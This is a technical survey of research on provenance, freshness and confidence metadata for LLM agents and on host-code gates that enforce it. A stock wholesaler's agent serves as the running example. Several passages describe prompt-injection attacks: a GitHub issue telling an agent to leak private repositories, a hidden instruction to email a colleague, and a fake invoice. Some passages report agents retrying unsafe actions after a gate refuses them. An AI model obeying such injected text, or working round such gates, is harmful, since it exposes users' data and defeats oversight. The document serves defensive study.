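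*Pramana* would have agents label each claim as a measurement, citation, inference or analogy. Code can check a measurement or citation against its source by a fixed procedure. An inference can be checked by a theorem prover, which returns the same result every time, or by a language model, which may not.

### Rules for a derived value

If the model used a tool to add the two counts, the tool could return the sum with its own metadata:

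```json
{
  "value": 55,
  "observed_at": "2026-10-05T06:00:00Z",
  "provenance": {
    "kind": "computed",
    "formula": "north + south",
    "inputs": [
      { "value": 40, "kind": "quoted",
        "observed_at": "2026-10-05T06:00:00Z",
        "source": "stock-export/2026-10-05" },
      { "value": 15, "kind": "quoted",
        "observed_at": "2026-10-06T08:00:00Z",
        "source": "south-live-count" }
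    ]
  }
}
```

A derived value takes the observation time of its oldest relevant input, here Monday's export. An input is relevant if it may have changed since somebody last checked it. For example, an agent might calculate a price in euros from this morning's exchange rate and a dollar price list that the wholesaler fixed in January for the whole year. The list still holds, so the observation time of the euro price is this morning.

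The sum's provenance is the union of its inputs' sources. Keeping each input's own record is also useful, because the label "computed" would otherwise hide that one input was a model's guess. The separate dates can also reveal double counting. If a van moved ten pumps from north to south on Monday afternoon, both counts include them, and the real total is 45 before accounting for any sales.

Confidence is harder to combine. Suppose a seal kit fits only if the photo shows a P-200, which has a probability of 0.9, and the pump dates from after the manufacturer changed the seal, which has a probability of 0.8. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, only a range is available. For two claims A and B with probabilities p and q:

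$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; \Pr(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p,\,q)$$

The first claim is wrong 10% of the time and the second 20%. If the errors never coincide, at least one claim is wrong 30% of the time, so the probability that both are right is 0.70. If the first claim is wrong only when the second is wrong too, that probability is 0.80.

The range is often enough for a decision. Here the whole range is below the 0.9 needed to ship a kit in the earlier example, so the agent should ask for another photo however the two claims depend on each other. The lower threshold of 0.75, for mistakes that cost less, lies inside the range, so the range alone doesn't settle that decision. Both claims rest on the same photo, and a blurred photo probably spoils both readings, so the true value is likely to be above 0.72. The wholesaler can find out how far above by checking how often the kits fitted.

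The range of possible confidence values widens quickly as the number of claims grows. If an answer needs ten claims to be true, each held at 0.95, its confidence is 0.60 if the claims are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95 if we don't know how they depend on each other.

Ordinary code can apply all these rules if the model leaves the arithmetic to tools. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes an agent for simulations that works this way. The agent must cite the tool result behind every number it reports. For numbers from raw output files, it uses mathematics and extraction tools that require a snippet of evidence and check the value against it.

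### Two reports with one origin

Two reports of the same fact combine differently from two claims that must both be true. Suppose two messages report that a delivery of pumps has arrived, each sender is right 80% of the time, and there was a 50% chance beforehand that the delivery had arrived. One message gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Two independent messages give 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second sender copied the first, the probability is still 80%.

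Maxwell describes the same problem on the web, where mirrored copies of one page can satisfy a rule that requires several sources. Provenance records let code count origins instead of reports. If both messages trace back to one driver's note, the union of their sources contains that note once.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests this distinction in groups of six agents that share a memory. One agent receives either a true report with an independent restatement, or a false report with a copy of it. Some copies are verbatim and others are reworded.

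### Sentences that name their tool result

A calculator can label a sum, but most of an agent's answer is prose. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to cite its evidence as it writes. Each tool call gets an identifier, such as `OCR_1` for the first call to a text-recognition tool. With each sentence of its answer, the model records the identifier, the relevant part of the tool's output and the sentence's relation to that output. The relation is "quotation" if the sentence repeats the output, "compression" if it condenses it, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from it.

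A verifier checks that the records follow the schema, that each cited tool call took place, that the cited evidence is genuine, and that it supports the sentence in the stated way. During reinforcement learning, the model received no reward unless its answer was correct and every record passed. When both conditions were met, the reward rose with the share of tool calls that the answer cited. A model that called three tools and cited two received a smaller reward than one that called only those two and cited both.

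For the wholesaler, the sentence "We have 55 in stock" would cite `stock_north_1` and `stock_south_1`. The model wouldn't have to repeat the dates, because the host could look them up under those identifiers.

Yu and colleagues tested three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 2,550 questions about images:

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Traceability accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
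| Examples of tool use | 70.94% | 4,949 | – |
| Examples with provenance records | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% |
| Records and reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% |

The final model's records also matched the reference records well, with an F1 of 90.52%. F1 combines the share of the model's records that were correct with the share of the reference records that the model produced.

Adding records to the training examples raised accuracy by only 2.6 points. The larger gain came with reinforcement learning, which the tool-only model never received, so the table alone doesn't show that provenance caused that gain. Removing one reward at a time gives better evidence. Accuracy fell to 74.58% without the reward for valid records and to 75.13% without the reward for citing the tools used. Removing the citation reward also raised the number of tool calls to 4,251.

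A language model judged whether the records were traceable, so some scores may reflect its mistakes. Yu and colleagues also caution that a valid record doesn't prove the answering model used the evidence it cites. It could answer from memory and then find a suitable passage to cite. To keep such cases out of the training data, they masked each cited piece of evidence and discarded the record if the answer and its provenance stayed the same.

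### Tracing sentences from outside the model

The wholesaler probably can't retrain a commercial model, but LMLineage doesn't need access to the model. It runs beside the agent and compares the input text with the output text. For each sentence of the answer, it finds the best-matching passage in every input document and selects the document whose passage is closest in meaning. The sentence gets that document's source labels, with a weight that depends on the similarity. The remaining weight goes to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, LMLineage assigned 66% of a sentence's weight to a tool result and 34% to the model.

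Hou and colleagues tested whether the program identified the right type of source (the user's request, a web page or the model itself). It was right for 65.7% to 79.4% of sentences, depending on which model had written them. The weights had a calibration error of about 0.45, which is too high to rely on them for judging which source a sentence came from. They were better at separating input from the model's own knowledge, with an error of about 0.18. These figures are rough because the reference labels cover only 71 Chinese sentences and a language model helped assign them.

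Even an accurate weight wouldn't be a confidence value, since a sentence can match an outdated export perfectly.

The same links can guide compaction. If no sentence has drawn on a document for two turns, LMLineage can replace that document with a summary of one or two sentences, but it keeps the user's instructions word for word. In ten scripted sessions, it never shortened a document that was still in use, but it shortened only 30% of those it should have. This method would protect an instruction such as "do not delete", but it might lose the date of a stock count, because that date sits in a tool result, which can be summarised. The host should therefore keep the original tool response outside the context, where it can still find the date after compaction.

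### Memories that keep their parents

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, deal with what happens when an agent writes a new memory from old ones. Their system signs each entry and records its parents, the entries that the model had in its context at the time. It also gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. Trust labels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content such as web pages. A new entry c gets its label from its parents p:

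$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the link's weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the entry takes the riskiest label among its strongly linked parents. This resembles the rule for dates, where the oldest relevant input determines the date.

In one test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document into its memory and retrieved only the summary in a later session. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and had no recorded source, whereas lineage preserved its link to the document and the label "external". A host can use such labels to block actions.

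Labels are harder to preserve across longer chains. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before, so the fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would preserve the label through four rewritings and lose it at the fifth. They recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of five links. Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids this problem, but then a harmless note is labeled "external" just because a web page was in the context when the agent wrote it.

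If no link exceeds the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted. This default is wrong for stock data, where an entry with lost lineage should be labeled "unknown". Operators can reverse the default, but this causes more false alarms. The tests of labels and thresholds were also small and scripted. They show that the rule works when the links are right, but they did not measure how reliably a judge would find the links in ordinary conversations.

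### Supported somewhere or by the named source

An answer can also attribute a true claim to the wrong source. Suppose the agent writes, "According to the live count, the north warehouse has 40 pumps," but the 40 comes from Monday's export. A checker that pools all the tool responses will find the number and approve the sentence, even though it presents a day-old figure as current.

Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, call this error cross-source conflation. In their example, an answer cites a patient's chart for the claim that a drug reduced mortality. The claim is supported somewhere, in the abstract of a clinical trial, but it isn't supported by the named source. Their program checks the answers of MCP agents in five steps:

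1. Split the answer into single claims, and keep the numbers, dates and any source that the answer names.
2. Find the source whose text is closest in meaning to each claim.
3. Estimate whether that source supports the claim. One of the tests is whether the claim's numbers appear in the source.
4. Compare that source with the one the answer names or implies.
5. Block the answer if any claim fails.

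The main test used 361 claims from 40 recorded runs of a medical agent. ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but also 67 of the 222 sound ones. It found the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one, though having at most two candidate sources per claim made this easier. MiniCheck, a checker that pools the evidence, was about as good at deciding which claims to block. Its F1 was 0.783 against ProvenanceGuard's 0.802, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ProvenanceGuard's advantage is that it also identifies the source.

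With many similar sources, the program found the right one for only 50.3% of claims, and got both the source and its relation to the claim right for 22.9%. For claims where another chart or patient on the same topic was a candidate, the shares were 39.2% and 12.7%. The wholesaler's exports would be at least as hard to tell apart by meaning, since Sunday's and Monday's files differ only in a few numbers. If the model writes an identifier with each sentence, as in TRACER, the checker has a definite source to test.

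The recorded runs don't show how often agents name the wrong source, because none of them mixed patient records with medical literature. Alvarez and colleagues therefore planted 50 false attributions, and the program caught all of them, but each was a single obvious swap. They also tested automatic repair on 281 full answers. The program blocked 173 and approved all 173 after repair, but in 144 of these the repair had replaced whatever the program couldn't verify with a cautious reply that made no claim.

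Each of these systems covers part of the path from a source to the final answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the whole path.

Claim checking also misses omissions. "The north warehouse has 40 pumps" passes because the export supports the number and the missing date isn't a claim. In the University of Michigan system, a supervisor names in advance which results the report must include, so the agent can't drop an inconvenient one. The wholesaler could similarly require the observation date of every stock figure.

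### What the customer should see

*Attacks by Content* (2025) cites the best practice for human experts, which is to show readers evidence of a source's reliability and to explain disagreements between sources. For the customer who wants 50 pumps, a good answer might be: "Our north warehouse had 40 at 6 a.m. on Monday, and our south warehouse has 15 this morning. The north figure is a day old, so we need to recount before we can promise 50 by Thursday."

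The date appears next to the number it qualifies, and the customer learns why the wholesaler can't promise delivery yet. File names, link weights and signatures would only distract a customer, but staff should be able to open them from the same answer. If a live count then finds 12 pumps in the north, the answer should include both figures, their times and a note that the wholesaler is relying on the later one.

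Asking the user for the missing information is often more helpful than giving them a probability. The customer with the broken pump can't do much with "between 70% and 80%", but can respond to "We can't tell which seal your pump has. Please send a photo of the serial plate."

It makes sense to show an answer's metadata only when it could change what the reader does, since customers will stop reading a notice that appears every time. Monday's date matters when the pumps sell fast, but a customer who wants two of a slow-selling item doesn't need it.

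The host can take the date from the tool response that the sentence cites and add it itself, so the warning doesn't depend on the model. But if the sentence cites the wrong response, the host will print the wrong date, and the customer will have no reason to doubt it.

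## Letting code outside the model act on the metadata

Showing a date next to the stock figure warns the customer, but it doesn't stop the agent from promising 30 pumps that the wholesaler may not have. A gate can prevent this because it is host code that checks the date after the model requests a step and before the step takes effect.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) formally defines a gate. The gate takes the proposed action, the record of what the agent has already done and any scores from other checks, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Its "utility loss" is the probability that it blocks or changes an action that complied with the rules.

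### A gate on the delivery promise

If the model promises delivery in an ordinary sentence, the host has to detect the promise in the text before blocking it. The wholesaler's developer can avoid this by providing a tool, `promise_delivery`, that reserves the pumps and sends the customer a confirmation, which is the only binding promise.

At 50 sales a day, a count of 40 covers this order for 4.8 hours, so the developer sets the limit at four:

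```
MAX_AGE = 4 hours

too_old(count):
    return count.observed_at is missing or null
        or now() - count.observed_at > MAX_AGE

before promise_delivery(item, quantity, stock_ref):
    count = stored_responses[stock_ref]
    if count is missing or count.item != item:
        return refuse("no_stock_count")
    if too_old(count):
        count = fetch_live_count(item)
    if too_old(count):
        if staff_on_duty():
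            return ask_person(item, quantity, count)
        return refuse("stock_too_old", count)
    if count.value < quantity:
        return refuse("not_enough_stock", count)
    return allow()
```

Monday's count is 26 hours old, so the host fetches a live one. If that count is 12, the gate refuses the promise. If the fetch times out, the response has no observation time, so the gate passes the order to staff or, at night, refuses it. The refusals need their own types because the six abstention reasons describe failed lookups, and here the lookup may have worked. The model still writes the reply to the customer and may word it badly, but it can't reserve the pumps.

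*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends putting such checks in the hooks that most agent frameworks provide around tool calls. Code in these hooks runs outside the model, so hostile text in the context can't disable it. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft Foundry already applies checks to tool calls and tool responses, and Microsoft's Agent 365 enforces policy at a gateway whenever an agent calls a registered tool. A developer who uses one of these services may only need to write the rule.

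### A retyped number has no date

The gate takes `stock_ref`, the identifier of a stored tool response, instead of the number 40. If the model typed 40 into the call, the host couldn't tell whether it came from Monday's export or a live count, or whether the model made it up. The host could search the earlier responses for a 40, but a number that small may appear in several of them. With a reference, the host uses its own copy of the response, which still has its date, so the model can't make an old count look new. The model can still pass the wrong reference, so the gate compares the item numbers.

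Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured what happens when the model does the copying. Their agents proposed changes to records, such as deleting a file or granting a role. Each record had a version number that normally increased when its contents changed. Another program could change a record after the agent read it. The gate compared the version the agent read with the current one.

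Unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the gate used the version number that the model had written in its request, and in none when the host had recorded the number itself. Most of the failures came from one of the three models, Phi-4-mini, which miscopied the number in 43.7% of its requests. If the wrong number matched the record's new version, the check passed. The Qwen and Gemma models copied almost perfectly, and their failure rate was at most 1.1%. All three models are small, and larger ones would probably copy better, but a reference removes the risk altogether.

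### Checking the date or checking the stock

The same study provides a direct test of freshness gates, although it used version numbers instead of ages. Its main example is a data snapshot that an agent wants to promote to active use. An auditor's note changes the snapshot's version but doesn't affect whether it is safe to promote. A failed validation also changes the version, and does make it unsafe. Zheng and colleagues ran such pairs for 16 operations on a real database, with three kinds of gate:

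| What the gate checked | Harmless changes that caused a block | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system had changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether this record had changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the required facts still held | 0% | 74.4% |

Without a gate, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. None of the three gates let an unsafe write through under the conditions the rules covered. The gates' completion rates depend on the mix of harmless and harmful changes, which the researchers chose, but their ranking would probably be the same in most systems where harmless changes are common.

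For the wholesaler, the second gate would block the order if a single pump had sold since the count, even though 39 remained. The third would check whether at least 30 pumps were free when reserving them. If the warehouse system can reserve the pumps only when that check passes, the age of the model's count no longer matters for safety. I would use an age limit only for data that the host can't check live, such as a supplier's nightly stock list.

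The check and the reservation should be a single database operation. In the pseudocode above, another customer could take the pumps between `allow()` and the reservation. Zheng and colleagues tested a gate with the same gap. When another program changed the record exactly in that gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, as many as with no gate. When changes arrived at random, the share was at most 0.2%. *Approved Too Late* (2026) describes the general problem of approvals that can go stale before the actions they permit.

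A gate that checks facts can check only those named in its rules. The researchers added five hazards that the rules didn't mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the third gate let all five through. The record-version gate stopped three, because those three also changed the record's version. If the wholesaler's rule covers only free stock, it will miss a compliance hold that somebody placed on the pumps a minute ago.

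### Labels that stay with each value

Most systems that enforce metadata outside the model were built to stop prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, FIDES. It adds a metadata field to a tool's JSON response, either for the whole response or for individual parts. This field records whether the data comes from a trusted source and who may read it. Before each tool call, code applies two rules. An action with consequences may run only if no untrusted data influenced the request, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

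Under these rules, one email from a stranger could block the agent for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted values in variables and giving the model only their names. If the user asks for three emails to be forwarded, the model makes two calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)
```

The main model never reads the emails, so a hidden instruction in one can't change the recipient. If the task depends on what the emails say, such as whether one requests a meeting, a second model without tools can read them and return only "yes" or "no". A yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack, so a policy can let the main model act on it.

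Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools. An ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 attacks. With the rules in force, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The labels were also correct by design, since the researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The table shows the cost in completed tasks when there was no attack, with GPT-4o as the model:

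| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four environments fell from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Part of the remaining loss came from the model, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models are stronger still and might lose fewer tasks.

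CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is stricter. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, based only on the user's request. A separate program runs the plan, and a second model extracts values from untrusted text. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy function allows or denies each tool call. An injected instruction can change a value but not the plan. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the main difference from FIDES is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent may choose to inspect a result and accept limits on what it can do afterwards.

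The wholesaler's agent often has to look at the stock before it decides what to do, so CaMeL would suit it poorly.

### Labels on tools

FIDES and CaMeL need a label for every value, which somebody has to supply. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis (Ntousakis, 2026), presents SAMOS, a simpler approach that labels whole tools. The developer or administrator marks the data each tool reads and the data it writes as high or low in confidentiality. All calls between MCP clients and servers pass through a gateway that tracks the session's level and enforces the rules.

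The thesis applies SAMOS to a real attack on GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts an issue in a public repository, asking the agent to read the owner's other repositories and publish what it finds. Once the agent has read the issue, the gateway marks the session as low in confidentiality and then blocks the attempt to open a private repository. This case study is the only evidence, and Ntousakis didn't measure how many attacks SAMOS stops or how many ordinary tasks it prevents. A legitimate request to fix a public issue using a private file would presumably fail too.

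In this case, no single label is right for the GitHub tool, because it reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having it return a confidentiality label in each response, though only the second option works for dates.

### The source of each argument

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and co-authors, 2026) tracks where the agent got each argument of a tool call. The agent must state the source of every value and whether it copied, derived or generated it. Code then compares the call with patterns from earlier runs, both legitimate runs and attacks. If the pattern is ambiguous, the code looks up sensitive values in a list of known values and passes the remaining cases to a second language model.

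Provenance helps when a list of approved values can't. In one test environment, some users want to email a colleague called Lily, while in other runs an attacker hides an instruction to email her in data the agent reads. Her address is the same in both cases, but in the attack it comes from an untrusted tool response and the user never asked for an email.

The paper's abstract reports that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. But the researchers had fitted the program to the same runs they tested it on. The other rows for Agent-Sentry in the table use runs it had not seen, all with the version based on fixed rules:

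| System and how it was fitted | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, fitted to the test runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, fitted to other runs of the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, fitted to a different benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

Protection hardly changed on new runs, but Agent-Sentry wrongly stopped between one in eight and one in five legitimate runs, up from about one in twenty. CaMeL blocked nearly everything, including most of the legitimate work, and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 5.5 for Agent-Sentry. The CaMeL figures come from a competing system's developers.

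Agent-Sentry also depends on the model to report its sources accurately. Its code catches some errors, for example by checking that a value the agent attributes to the user appears in the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this reduces the problem but does not remove it. References to stored values would be more reliable, at least for values that the agent passes on unchanged.

### Claims that need a proof

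All of these gates guard tool calls. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless for their purposes, and Agent-Sentry doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's answer. But for the wholesaler, a reply such as "We have 55 in stock" can do damage by itself.

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, puts the gate on the claim. The system, EG-VAR, works with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs:

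1. A language model translates the user's question into a formal statement with a blank for the answer.
2. Tools fetch values from a table, and the host records each result as evidence. The model can't create such a record.
3. Rules that a curator has checked in advance state what each table entry means. One might state that a number in the "free" column is the number of pumps available for sale.
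4. The model fills in the answer and proposes a proof from the evidence and the rules.
5. Lean checks the proof. If it is valid, the host releases the answer as `VERIFIED`. If the model finds no valid proof, the host returns `ABSTAIN`.

EG-VAR answered all 120 questions about tables correctly when it received a ready-made formal statement. The same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly. When a model also had to write the formal statement, as it would in practice, EG-VAR answered 84.2% correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 87.5% with a Claude Opus model. With Sonnet, it formalised the wrong question in 3.3% of cases and gave no answer in 6.7%. The rest were ambiguous questions or benchmark errors, which the first test didn't count separately, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the full system probably answers fewer questions correctly than a plain agent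 with tools, but it usually declines when it can't prove an answer. The plain agent gave its six wrong answers with no sign that they differed from its right ones.

EG-VAR also has grades of evidence below "verified": "supported", "plausible" and "speculative". A rule can lower a grade when data is out of date, and nothing can raise it again. The wholesaler could grade Monday's count as "supported" and require "verified" for a delivery promise. Ren's experiments don't test this use.

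### From security labels to dates and probabilities

FIDES, CaMeL, SAMOS and Agent-Sentry enforce security labels. They show that code can act on metadata reliably, but applying their results to freshness or confidence is an inference. The code would be nearly the same, since `age < 4 hours` is as easy to evaluate as `source == trusted`, but the guarantees would differ. A developer can often permanently label a source as untrusted, whereas the age of a stock count changes by the minute, and how much that age matters depends on the order. A confidence gate also lets errors through by design, since even results with a calibrated confidence of 0.9 are wrong one time in ten.

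Zheng and colleagues' study narrows the gap for freshness, because version numbers serve the same purpose as dates. Their results for confidence are discouraging. They asked the models how sure they were of each proposed change, and the ratings separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as chance (the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.57). In the main test, 87% of the ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale. The models couldn't have done much better, because the record had changed after they read it. None of these experiments used a tool's own tested confidence, which is a different signal, in a gate.

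*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes setting confidence thresholds according to the impact of the action. When confidence is low, an agent could still produce a summary with a warning, but it couldn't transfer money. This fits the earlier seal kit arithmetic, where the threshold depended on the cost of a mistake. The paper reports no test of the proposal.

### Objections to gates

A four-hour limit is crude. It makes the host reject a five-hour-old count of 400 pumps, even though an order for 30 would be safe. The host can instead calculate the limit for each order, which for this order would allow a count more than seven days old. This calculation assumes steady sales, so the developer should subtract a margin. A conditional reservation avoids the need for an estimate.

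A false field is more serious. If the warehouse tool stamps every count with the time of the query, the gate will approve every promise, more consistently than a model would. A gate can also use stale data itself. In one deliberately faulty version that Zheng and colleagues tested, the gate read permissions from a cache and allowed actions that had just lost permission. Ren also warns that a wrong rule about what a table means can certify a wrong claim. Model Context Protocol suggests that a policy engine can use imperfect hints if it compares them with other signals. The wholesaler could run a live count for one promise in twenty, even when the date looks recent, and compare it with the tool's count, which would soon expose a tool with false dates.

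The developer also has to decide what happens when the gate's code crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the tool call proceed in that case so that a bug in a gate wouldn't block legitimate work. I would do the same for stock queries but refuse delivery promises.

The same study provides the best evidence against the objection that gates prevent useful work. Its agents handled requests to a simulated airline, whose tools would carry out a cancellation even when the airline's policy forbade it. Four small gates checked each request against the booking database. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o-mini, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. The gates helped because they blocked forbidden changes that would have made the task fail. Gates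 brought no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules.

Results also varied between gates. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the baggage gate blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. Both were short pieces of ordinary code written from the same policy document, so a developer should check a gate's blocks against correct outcomes before relying on it.

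A gate can also leave the agent stuck. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that the wording of a refusal strongly affects whether agents retry an unsafe action. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, but in only 1.6% when the refusal named the failed condition and its current value. The refusals in the pseudocode therefore return the latest count. The models in this test were small, so the exact rates may differ for larger models.

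Some decisions can't be reduced to a rule. A customer may write, "We need about 30, but the hospital job comes first if you're short." Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can decide from the current data and the arguments of the call. The wholesaler can let the model interpret the message and propose an order, then apply the gate only to the reservation. If the host instead passes unclear cases to a second model, as Agent-Sentry does, the outcome again depends on a model's judgment. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that their second model would probably miss a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one except for the account number.

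A gate also can't supply a good action the agent never proposes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that the failures left after adding a gate were omissions. If the live count is 12, the wholesaler's gate will stop a promise of 30 pumps, but the model still has to offer the customer 12 by Thursday and the rest later.
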